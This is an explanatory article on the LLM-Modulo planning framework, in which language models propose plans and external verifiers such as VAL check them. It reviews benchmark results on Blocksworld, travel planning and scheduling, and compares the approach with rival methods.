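# Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo framework: language models that propose plans and external verifiers that check them

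## 2022–2023: the planning experiments that led to the proposal

LLM-Modulo is a design for solving planning problems with a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model proposes a plan, separate programs test it, and the problems they find are sent back to the model until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University described the full design in a 2024 paper, which also argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own. Kambhampati is a computer scientist who studies automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that work out sequences of actions, and was working on it long before language models. In 1992, Kambhampati and James Hendler published a theory of how a program can modify and reuse old plans.

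Both halves of the 2024 paper rest on experiments that the group began in 2022. Following them takes a little planning vocabulary.

### Plans, solvers and verifiers

Blocksworld is the most popular toy example in planning. It has a table, some blocks, and one hand that moves one block at a time. In one three-block problem, C starts on A, A and B start on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A *state* is the list of facts that are true at a given moment, such as "C is on A", "the hand is empty" or "B is clear" (nothing is on top of it). An *action* has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The hand can pick up B only if B is clear, B is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds B and those three facts are false.

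A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent can carry out from the starting state to reach a state that meets the goal. Here six actions are enough: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. Someone who starts with the goal "A on B" can reach it in four actions but then has to undo it, because B can't be moved while A is on it. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from goals that interfere with each other in this way.

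The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal notation for the same ingredients. Each action $a$ has a set of preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, a set of facts it adds and a set it deletes. The action is executable in a state $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is valid if every action is executable when its turn comes and the last state contains all the goal facts.

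Checking a plan takes a single pass through its actions. VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004, does this and outputs any errors, either an action with an unmet precondition or a goal that the plan doesn't achieve. VAL is a verifier, so it doesn't find plans. A solver (or planner) does that by searching the possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows very quickly as plans get longer.

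### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned this machinery into a test for language models. A generator makes random problems, a translator turns the PDDL into English sentences, the model answers, and the translator turns the answer back into PDDL for VAL to grade. The test deliberately keeps human opinion out of the grading, because many earlier claims about planning models involved tasks like wedding plans and kitchen chores, where readers tend to give a plausible-looking plan the benefit of the doubt. The benchmark has eight kinds of question, which include producing a plan, judging whether a given plan works, predicting the state after a series of actions, and replanning after an unexpected change. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems.

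Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model they tested, worked on average across domains. Scores varied widely by domain. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocksworld problems and 14% of those in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. Having GPT-4 write out the state before and after every action raised its Blocksworld score only to 36%. The older GPT-3 reached about 20% in Blocksworld after further training on 1,000 solved problems. Of 50 people who each received one Blocksworld problem, 39 found a valid plan.

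A second test did more to shape the group's views. In Mystery Blocksworld the problems stay the same and the words change: "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still spells out each precondition and effect under the new names. To a solver nothing has changed. (Drew McDermott had introduced disguised domains of this kind into the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing planners weren't relying on knowledge of particular domains.)

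GPT-4, given no worked example, solved 34.6% of the 600 ordinary problems but only one of the disguised ones (0.16%), according to a table in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the paper that proposed LLM-Modulo. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the table, fell from 59.3% to zero. All of these models predate OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) examined.

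The group inferred from this drop that the models were doing "approximate retrieval". If GPT-4 had been working out consequences from the rules, changing the names shouldn't have mattered, because the prompt still contained all the rules. But if it was piecing together something that resembled block-stacking text from its training data, the change would have removed the familiar words it relied on. Two other observations supported this inference. GPT-4 did no better on problems with short solutions than on those with long ones, though it would be expected to if it were searching. And an older model failed some problems it had previously solved when the researchers changed the worked example in the prompt.

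The inference that GPT-4 relied on retrieval is reasonable but goes slightly beyond the data. The test directly shows only that performance depended on familiar names. Words like "attack" and "harmony" have meanings that could mislead even a reader who does reason. The human volunteers saw only the ordinary version, so we don't know how much the renaming would have lowered their 78% score. In a variant that used random strings as names, which removes the misleading meanings, GPT-4 solved 2% of the problems with an example and none without one. This makes retrieval a more plausible explanation, though strings of sixteen random characters are also hard to keep track of.

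### GPT-4 with VAL in the loop

The name LLM-Modulo already appears in the 2023 study, where it covers two ways of using a model that mostly gets plans wrong. One was to give GPT-4's plan to LPG, a solver that repairs flawed plans. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. GPT-4's faulty plans were evidently partly right, although LPG does the planning in this set-up.

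In the other method, GPT-4 wrote a plan, VAL checked it, and a script turned VAL's output into a new prompt (a "backprompt") asking for another plan. In one run, GPT-4's first action was to lift a red block that had a yellow block on top of it. The backprompt identified step 1 and the unmet condition, that the red block be clear. The next plan moved the yellow block first but failed at step 7. The 2024 framework developed directly from this method, adding several critics and a component to merge their findings.

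Valmeekam and colleagues ran this loop on 50 problems per domain, for up to 15 rounds each. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 41 problems in Blocksworld (82%), 35 in Logistics (70%) and 5 in Mystery Blocksworld (10%). When it succeeded in Blocksworld and Logistics, it took between three and four rounds on average.

The 82% and 70% are success rates on a sample of 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed, though later papers have quoted them as overall success rates. If the sample is typical, GPT-4's first tries and the loop together would solve about 88% of Blocksworld problems and 74% of Logistics problems.

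The 10% result is harder to interpret. In one Mystery Blocksworld run, GPT-4 produced six invalid plans, then replied that the goal was impossible and kept giving that answer until the rounds ran out, although a four-action plan existed. The English prompt for that run mistakenly lists the same fact as both true and false after the "overcome" action, which may have contributed to the failure. The result still fits the earlier ones, since a verifier can approve a good plan only if the model produces one.

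### GPT-4 as its own critic

VAL needs a formal model of the domain, which somebody has to write. Using GPT-4 to check plans instead would save that work. For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one, which was a reasonable argument that GPT-4 could do it, but Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that the argument applied. They argued that a problem's difficulty affects a system that computes the answer but should be irrelevant to one that retrieves it. There is no special reason to expect a model that has seen many correct plans but few corrections of bad ones to be good at criticism.

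Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) examined this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, after presenting first results at a workshop in 2023. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains: Blocksworld, its Mystery version, graph colouring and the Game of 24. In graph colouring, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each domain has a sound verifier, meaning one that never passes a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

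The researchers compared a single answer with two kinds of loop, both capped at 15 rounds. In one, a second call to GPT-4 judged and criticised the answer, and in the other, the sound verifier did. They also tried giving GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no feedback or memory of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer.

| Problems solved | Single answer | GPT-4 criticises itself | Sound verifier names first error | Sound verifier, no feedback, 15 tries | Same, 25 tries |
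|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-criticism made results worse in three of the four domains, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. Each wrongful rejection prompts another answer, which is usually worse, and the system is left with the last one when the rounds run out. The written criticisms were also unreliable. For graph colouring, they often cited nonexistent connections, which steers the next attempt in the wrong direction.

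Overall, GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the 500 colourings correctly. A checker that rejected every colouring would have scored 76.4%, because 382 of them were wrong.

Blocksworld is the exception. There self-criticism raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 55%, even though GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of valid plans and wrongly accepted 19% of invalid ones. In the Game of 24, asking GPT-4 to check step by step raised its checking accuracy from 87% to 99% and the self-criticism loop's score from 3% to 32%, not far below the 38% achieved with the sound verifier. The same instruction lowered the graph colouring score from 2% to zero. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 was usually too poor a critic to trust better than it supports the blanket claim that language models cannot verify.

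Later work at Google DeepMind goes further in that direction. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the critic the full action definitions and told it to check each action's preconditions in order and write down the resulting state, which is more or less what VAL does. Without an outside verifier, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. The gain was smaller on a harder Logistics set, from 18.9% to 32.8%, and a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, didn't improve in Blocksworld at all. The 2023 pessimism about self-criticism now seems partly due to the limits of GPT-4 and the prompts of the time.

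More surprisingly, asking the same question up to 15 times without feedback did as well as detailed feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. It achieved about 70% of the gain from detailed feedback in the Game of 24 and 60% in Blocksworld, the only domain where naming the error clearly helped. Repeating a short prompt also uses far fewer tokens than sending a growing history of failures, so Stechly and colleagues could allow 25 tries, which beat feedback in every domain except Blocksworld.

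Guessing many times isn't enough by itself. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers without using a verifier, scores were roughly the same as with a single answer. Most of the benefit comes from reliably recognising the right guess. This supports LLM-Modulo's use of verifiers but raises some doubt about the value of backprompting, which is meant to tell the model what went wrong.

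### Planning without an outside verifier

Bilgehan Sel, Ruoxi Jia and Ming Jin at Virginia Tech thought the group had given up on unaided models too early. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) presented a prompting method called AoT+ (for "Algorithm of Thoughts") that gets a plan out of the model in one response. The prompt contains worked examples of a search, including dead ends and backtracking. The researchers build these by splicing random stretches of failed attempts into a successful one, always finishing on the steps that reach the goal. The examples also restate the full state of the problem at intervals and give each state a numbered label. These labeled restatements account for most of the improvement. In long answers, models tend to lose track of which block is where, and a recent restatement means they don't have to reconstruct the current state.

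With AoT+, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, up from 35% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 80% of Logistics problems, up from 14%. In Blocksworld, Claude also solved 82% and the open model LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 77%, but the smallest LLaMA solved only 5%. The method used about a third as many tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) in Blocksworld as the loop with VAL. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models of that generation could not plan by themselves, at least in ordinary Blocksworld. However, none of the paper's benchmarks disguises the names, so the models may have been retrieving plans from their training data.

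The comparison with LLM-Modulo is less reliable. Sel and colleagues report 82% and 70% for GPT-4 with the loop, the same figures that the 2023 study measured on previously failed problems. If they carried those numbers over, their table understates the loop's performance. Their Blocksworld result for Claude is also odd, at 19% with the loop and 43% with step-by-step prompting. A loop with a sound verifier can't score below its own first answers, because the verifier accepts every correct one. The loop must therefore have started from a much worse prompt.

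AoT+ is not sound, meaning that its outputs are not guaranteed to be correct. Sel and colleagues used a PDDL checker only to score finished plans, not to filter them. Roughly 18 of every 100 Blocksworld plans that GPT-4 outputs with AoT+ are therefore wrong, and they look just like the correct ones. With VAL in the loop, the system returns no plan when it fails. A user could combine the two, with AoT+ improving the guesses and VAL rejecting the bad ones.

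## 2024: how the LLM-Modulo framework works

In February 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues released a position paper that expanded the loop with VAL into a general design. They presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. In it, they reject two views of language models, one as too optimistic and the other as too pessimistic.

### Planners or translators

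The authors reject the optimistic view that a model can plan by itself if it gets the right prompt. Besides citing their earlier experiments, they argue that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning because it uses a fixed amount of computation on each token it outputs, even when no program could be sure of settling the question. This argument is more convincing for one-word answers than for long ones, since a model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more before it answers. The authors' only reply, in a footnote, is that asking for intermediate steps changes the original prompt.

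Kambhampati also presented new results on the disguised blocks in *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, a tutorial at the same conference. A prompt that translated every disguised term back into block-stacking language raised GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld only from 4.3% to 10%. Five people each tried a disguised problem, with a $15 bonus for success, and all five solved it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can cope with the renaming if they have a reason to make the effort.

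The pessimistic view is that language models should only translate. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate an English description of a problem into PDDL, passed it to the solver Fast Downward, and had GPT-4 translate the resulting plan back into English. Someone had to write the rules of each domain beforehand and supply one worked example of a translation. The system solved 18 of 20 Blocksworld problems with that example in the prompt and none without it. In one failed attempt, GPT-4 made up a fact called "empty" and left out that a block was on the table.

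Kambhampati and colleagues thought this wasted most of what a model has to offer, which is broad but unreliable knowledge of how people get things done. GPT-4's failed plans partly support this view. When the group ignored all preconditions and all facts that actions make false, about three quarters of GPT-4's plans reached their goals, according to Kambhampati's tutorial. So GPT-4 usually picked relevant actions but often failed to fit them together.

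The name LLM-Modulo is loosely based on SAT Modulo Theories, a technique in automated logic. A SAT solver tries to make a logical formula true by setting each of its parts to true or false. It ignores what the parts mean, so it may set both "x is over 5" and "x is under 3" to true. A second program, which handles arithmetic, rejects that combination, and the SAT solver adds the conflict to its formula and tries again. LLM-Modulo replaces the SAT solver with a language model and the arithmetic program with critics. A SAT solver never returns to a combination it has ruled out, so it eventually runs out of combinations, whereas a language model can repeat the same mistake in every round.

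### The parts of the loop

The loop starts with a problem specification, which can be in ordinary language. If the user has left something out, the model can help add it. The model then writes a candidate plan.

Critics may need the plan in different forms. For example, VAL reads PDDL, while a critic that checks for scheduling conflicts may need a timeline. Each critic can therefore have a "reformulator", usually the same language model, to convert the plan. Another critic can check the syntax of the conversion. A syntax check won't reveal whether the conversion changed the plan's meaning, so the safest output is the converted version that the critics tested.

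"Hard" critics test correctness: whether each action is possible when its turn comes, whether the timing works, and whether the plan stays within its resources. They can be programs like VAL, simulators or unit tests. "Soft" critics judge style and preference, such as whether a robot's behaviour would seem odd to the people around it. Kambhampati and colleagues allow language models to be soft critics but not hard ones. In one of their experiments, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, caught 69% of the undesirable behaviour in videos of robots, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid. That may be good enough for advice on style, but not for guarantees.

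A critic that rejects a plan can output only "no", name one fault, list all the faults, or suggest a repair. Suggesting repairs requires some ability to plan, so the authors propose building critics that do this around partial planners, which work on part of the problem or a simplified version of it.

The meta-controller merges these findings into one backprompt. It can take the critics in turn or have the language model summarise their criticisms. It can also steer the model towards a different kind of plan, which helps when the model keeps proposing variations of one bad idea. Kambhampati interprets Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore branching lines of reasoning, as a hand-designed way to get more varied guesses. In the Game of 24, his group came within 4% of Tree of Thoughts' score by sampling 150 varied answers directly.

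The model generates a new candidate plan from the backprompt, and the cycle repeats until every hard critic passes the plan or the loop reaches its limit on rounds, which was 10 in the travel experiments.

The language model thus has several jobs besides guessing plans, and something different checks each of them:

| What the language model does | What checks it |
|---|---|
| Guesses plans | The critics |
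| Converts plans into each critic's format | A format critic (syntax only) |
| Helps complete a vague request | The user |
| Drafts the rules of the domain, code for critics, or a list of critics to include | A domain expert |
| Judges style as a soft critic | Nothing |

### Where people take part

People have two roles in this framework. A domain expert works with the model once per domain to write down the rules that the hard critics will apply. An end user works with the model once per problem to settle what the request means. Neither reads the candidate plans and tells the model what to fix.

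The framework doesn't rely on a person to prompt the model repeatedly, partly because that would take too much time and partly because of the Clever Hans effect. The effect is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but was actually responding to small, unintended movements by questioners who knew the answers. Similarly, someone who knows the right plan and keeps asking "are you sure about step 3?" can steer a model to it, then credit the model with the planning. Kambhampati also points out that a person who doesn't know the domain well may approve a plan that looks fine but can't be carried out. An automatic critic can also reveal much of the answer, especially if it suggests repairs, but its contribution is written in code, so anyone can see how much it helped.

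### One round of a travel plan

In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to travel planning. One request, from the TravelPlanner benchmark, is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, 13 to 15 March 2022, for at most $1,400. The benchmark supplies lists of flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) shows a round of the loop for this request. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the lists, the request and an example of the required format. For the first day it chose a flight leaving at 09:19, two attractions, lunch at Exotic India, dinner at Twigly, and lodging at "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute".

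A format critic first checks that a program can read the answer and that no field is missing, since the other critics can't work otherwise. Those critics then check such things as the budget, the room type and whether the itinerary's details are valid. In the travel experiments, some of these checks count as style, including the validity of the details, which most people would call correctness. This makes little difference in practice, because the travel loop stops only when every critic, including the soft (style) ones, passes the plan.

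The critics found that the room had a minimum stay the plan didn't meet, and that the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the data. The meta-controller, which here does little more than combine the critics' feedback, put both faults into a backprompt with the original instructions, the request and the rejected plan, and asked for a corrected version.

This backprompt lists all the faults but doesn't suggest repairs. It doesn't give the minimum stay (presumably three nights or more, as the trip has only two) or name a suitable room. GPT-4o-mini has to find another room in the lists, and the new room may exceed the budget, which would lead to another round.

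None of the critics flagged a room listed in Myrtle Beach that is next to the Pratt Institute in New York. Their only information about the room's location comes from the benchmark's invented listings.

### What the loop guarantees

LLM-Modulo is *sound* if every plan it outputs is correct by the standard that its hard critics encode. Let $A_i$ be the set of plans that hard critic $i$ accepts. With $n$ hard critics, the loop outputs a plan $x$ only if

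$$x \in A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n.$$

If each critic accepts only plans that meet its own requirement, then $x$ meets all $n$ requirements. This holds however bad the language model is, since a worse model only makes the loop more likely to end without a plan. The guarantee covers only the $n$ requirements that somebody encoded. If no critic checks opening hours, the system can send the traveller to a closed museum. If a price in the data is out of date, the plan's real cost can exceed the budget.

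*Completeness* means that the system finds a solution whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo doesn't guarantee this. Kambhampati and colleagues say that completeness depends on the model's ability to generate all potentially relevant candidates, and any limit on the number of rounds makes it harder to achieve. A critic that wrongly rejects good plans also makes the system less complete, though still sound. Most classical solvers, by contrast, are both sound and complete, as Liu and colleagues note, at least given enough time. Some can also establish that a problem has no solution, but when LLM-Modulo runs out of rounds, the user doesn't know whether the problem is impossible or the model didn't find the answer.

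Some simple probability shows how far repeated guessing can go. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a $p = 0.10$ chance of being right on each attempt would solve about 65% of the problems in $k = 10$ independent attempts, as long as a verifier identifies the right answers.

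That calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model has a 20% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. The average is still 10%, but ten tries now solve only 45% of the problems, and no number of tries can solve more than 50%. Putting the average $p$ into the formula gives an upper limit for blind retrying because the formula is concave in $p$, meaning that an increase in $p$ helps less when $p$ is already high.

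Results can fall far below this limit. In the earlier tests with a sound verifier and no feedback, GPT-4 solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems and 40% of the graph colourings within 15 tries. The formula, with GPT-4's single-answer scores as $p$, gives 54% and 93%. Each score comes from 100 problems and only roughly estimates the average $p$, but the gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. GPT-4 evidently had a fair chance on some problems and almost none on others.

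Backprompts change the calculation because the tries are no longer independent. Useful feedback can raise $p$ from one round to the next, allowing the loop to exceed the limit for blind retrying, but feedback can also keep a model close to a plan it should abandon. In the travel experiments, Gundawar and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so they always picked the most likely next token. Repeating an identical prompt would then produce much the same answer, so the variety has to come from the backprompts.

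### Why not use a solver?

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a solver can handle the problem, using it can be orders of magnitude more efficient. They argue, however, that a solver accepts only problems that fit its formal language and leaves users to work out whether theirs does, while a language model will attempt any problem. Kambhampati summarizes the relation between solvers and verifiers as "Solver ≈ Verifier + Search". LLM-Modulo keeps the verifier and replaces the search with the language model's guesses.

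Verifiers are also easier to combine than solvers. Two verifiers that check different requirements can test the same plan, whereas two solvers that each handle only some of the requirements will produce separate plans that ignore the rest. Kambhampati and his coauthors compare this to mission planning at NASA, where people and programs each examine a proposed plan and can at most report that they found no problem within their own area.

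This argument works well when the requirements come in different forms, such as PDDL rules for the order of actions, a simulator for power use and ordinary code for the budget. It is weak for Blocksworld and Logistics, where the group first tried the loop, because anyone who has the PDDL file that VAL needs can give the same file to a solver.

Solvers have trouble with search, though this is sometimes easy to avoid. In the cocktail-making domain that Liu and colleagues tested, a planner that had to find the shortest plan solved 20% of the tasks within its 200-second limit, while one that could return longer plans solved all of them.

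### Who writes the critics?

The guarantee depends on how good the critics are, and someone has to write them. Kambhampati and colleagues raise the same objection to using a simulator instead, since "someone has to write that simulator too". They reply that the critics need writing only once per domain, and that a language model can do much of the work, with an expert correcting its draft.

In a small test during the travel experiments, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for constraints such as the budget, room types and variety of restaurants. After minor fixes to syntax and function calls, the generated critics worked as well as the existing ones, which came from the benchmark's own grading code. The researchers knew this because they could compare the two sets. In a new domain with no existing critics, an expert would have to notice a missing rule without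 that comparison.

It may be impossible to write a critic for some tasks. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) raises this objection, citing human emotion and ethics, and adds that a symbolic verifier can check only what its formal language can express. It proposes running a classical algorithm and having a language model make the individual judgements, including the verifier's if necessary. This extends to informal tasks but gives up the guarantee on them. LLM-Modulo's soft critics involve the same tradeoff, so neither approach can certify an answer about ethics. The objection about formal languages applies more to critics that use PDDL than to those written in ordinary code.

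### How new is it?

Programs that generate candidates and test them are about as old as AI, and some used language models before 2024. Kambhampati and colleagues cite two from Google DeepMind. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs that might solve a mathematical problem, and an evaluator runs and scores them. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a symbolic program tries to complete the proof. They also mention automatic programming, which has no ready-made solver and has long relied on tests.

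Kambhampati and colleagues claim only to be the first to put the idea in general form, and their contribution is mostly organisation. The category's boundaries are also unclear. They cite AlphaGeometry in the position paper as an example of generating and testing, but Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later list it among systems that use a solver. The second description seems more accurate, since AlphaGeometry's symbolic program itself searches for the proof.

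### Writing the search code instead

*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), a rival proposal that appeared two months after the position paper, questions whether a model should work on individual problems at all. Instead, the model writes a goal test and a successor function for a whole domain. The successor function lists the states that can follow a given state. An ordinary search algorithm then uses this code to solve individual problems. In the Game of 24, a state is the list of numbers that remain. From [6, 4], the successor function should return [24], [2] and [-2], among others, and the goal test should accept [24] but reject [24, 1].

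For the Game of 24, GPT-4 needed an average of 2.2 calls to produce working code, with a human expert pointing out its errors. The code solved all 1,362 puzzles in under two seconds. An earlier method that called the model throughout the search would have needed about 100,000 calls, according to VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive*. LLM-Modulo needs fewer calls than that earlier method because it calls the model for whole plans rather than for every search step. But with 15 rounds per puzzle, it could still need about 20,000 calls, and it wouldn't solve every puzzle.

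Kambhampati and colleagues' reply about solvers also applies to Thought of Search, which works when someone can describe the whole problem as states and moves and the search stays manageable. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) replaced the human expert with unit tests and reached 100% accuracy in all five of their domains with at least some models, but they left out large problems that would need a cleverer search. Thought of Search could probably handle a travel request with a budget and listed flights. A request that depends on a simulator or a person's approval would be harder.

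Generated code can also be wrong. In Blocksworld, several models wrote code that didn't check that the hand was empty before lifting a block off another, so the block already in the hand vanished from the state. Feedback from the tests often fixed this, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't guarantee soundness or completeness. They therefore checked every solution afterwards, using VAL for Blocksworld. Their method still uses an outside verifier, but without the repeated guessing.

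*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) replaces the tests with proof. A model writes a general plan for a whole domain and a proof that the plan is complete. It writes both in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This provides the completeness guarantee that LLM-Modulo lacks, but only for formally described domains.

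## 2024: tests on travel planning and scheduling

Travel planning was a better test of LLM-Modulo than Blocksworld because few people write travel requests in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The Arizona State group tried the framework on travel planning in May 2024 and added three scheduling tasks that November. Its scores are now out of date, because larger searches have since solved nearly all of the travel, trip and meeting problems.

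### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. Both Arizona State studies used the 180 requests in the validation set. A plan has to follow eight "commonsense" rules that the request doesn't state, such as not repeating a restaurant and respecting each room's minimum stay. It also has to meet the request's "hard" constraints, which can cover the budget, cuisine, room type, house rules and means of transport.

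Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request. The researchers then reset each budget using the cost of that plan, so every request has a solution, but often with little money to spare.

A plan passes only if it meets every constraint. In the easier version of the benchmark, the prompt contains all the necessary data. With one attempt per request in this version, GPT-4-Turbo's plans met 85% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 26% of the plans met all eight and 4.4% passed. When GPT-4 had to look up the data itself, it succeeded on 0.6% of requests.

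### The May 2024 study

Gundawar and colleagues found that up to ten rounds of the loop raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 4.4% (8 trips) to 20.6% (37 trips). GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from zero to 5% (9 trips), while three popular prompting methods had raised it to no more than 0.6%.

The researchers also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with only some of the critics:

| Critics in the loop | Requests solved |
|---|---|
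| Format only | 1.1% |
| Hard constraints only | 1.6% |
| Commonsense only | 2.8% |
| All | 5.0% |

The order is consistent with the claim that critics work well in combination, but the counts in the table are small (two, three, five and nine trips). A loop with fewer critics also accepts plans that break the rules it doesn't check, so it would score lower even if its feedback were equally useful.

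The critics most often flagged problems with the budget, the accommodation and details that didn't match the data. Format errors were more common with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the loop usually fixed them within the first few rounds.

The eight critics that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for this study worked after small fixes, but the prompts gave it a lot of help. They supplied the plan's format, the column names of the data tables and a ready-made function for transport costs. The prompt for the budget critic also listed which costs to add up. So a person had already decided what to check, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the code. None of the eight critics checks the minimum-stay rule, which the room in Myrtle Beach broke.

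### Trips, meetings and calendars

The November study added three tasks from *NATURAL PLAN*, a Google DeepMind benchmark (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024). Again, the prompt contains all the data.

In trip planning (1,600 problems), the model must put three to ten European cities in a workable order, using only direct flights. One request is for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only flights connect London with the other two cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1–7, London on days 7–10 and Bucharest on days 10–14. The stays add up to 16 days because each travel day counts for both cities.

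The meeting planning task (1,000 problems) is to see as many friends as possible in one day in San Francisco, given their locations, their free hours and the driving times. The calendar scheduling task (1,000 problems) is to find a time when everyone is free.

Zheng and colleagues also asked models to check and correct their own trip plans, which lowered the score of every model tested. In one example, GPT-4 flagged the stays as adding up to more than 14 days, overlooking that each travel day counts toward the stays in two cities.

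Gundawar and colleagues ran the loop for up to ten rounds on all four tasks:

| Problems solved | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The loop helped both models on every task. It helped much less on the hardest trips:

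| Hardest problems | Number | GPT-4o, before and after | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests with the most constraints | 60 | 1 → 8 | 0 → 12 |
| Trips to ten cities | 200 | 0 → 6 | 8 → 15 |
| Meetings with ten people | 100 | 8 → 19 | 11 → 32 |
| Calendars for two people over five days | 100 | 50 → 75 | 68 → 87 |

With the loop, GPT-4o solved 40% of all trips but only 3% of those with ten cities. One of the study's examples suggests that incomplete feedback was a reason. Asked for a 25-day trip to ten cities, the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote a plan that ran to day 32. The backprompt included the error in length (the stays totalled 41 days instead of 34, counting travel days twice) but not the fact that the first flight, from Dubrovnik to Stuttgart, doesn't exist. GPT-4o-mini could have fixed the length and still had an impossible plan, with one fewer round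 left to repair it.

### Feedback or just more tries?

By the retry formula, ten independent tries without feedback could give GPT-4o at most about 58% on TravelPlanner and 29% on trips.

The observed 24% on TravelPlanner is far below that limit, but real retrying would probably fall well short of it too, so the result doesn't show whether feedback is better or worse than retrying. On trips, the observed 40% is above the limit, so blind retrying can't explain it. This is the only one of the study's twelve combinations of model and task where the loop beats its limit.

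GPT-4o's starting score on trips is suspiciously low, though, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 39.4% for Claude. If GPT-4o kept making one simple mistake, a single correction could have been enough to fix plans that were otherwise nearly right. Format errors are a possible explanation, since the format critic catches them first. But Zheng and colleagues examined ten of GPT-4o's wrong trips in their own test, where it scored a similar 3.7%, and found that seven ignored the available flights and three had wrong dates.

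Because the temperature was 0, nearly all of the loop's gains must come from changes to the prompt. But any change to the prompt can produce a different answer, so the gains don't show that the content of the feedback mattered. Neither Arizona State study compares the loop with ten random samples per problem.

Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, with Gemini 1.5 Flash and a much larger budget. One method generated independent answers until an outside evaluator accepted one, up to a limit of 800. The other started from ten drafts and revised each up to 80 times using the evaluator's feedback.

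| Problems solved | One answer | Up to 800 independent tries | Revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% | 82.8% |
| Trips | 20.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| Meetings | 20.8% | 69.4% | 62.0% |

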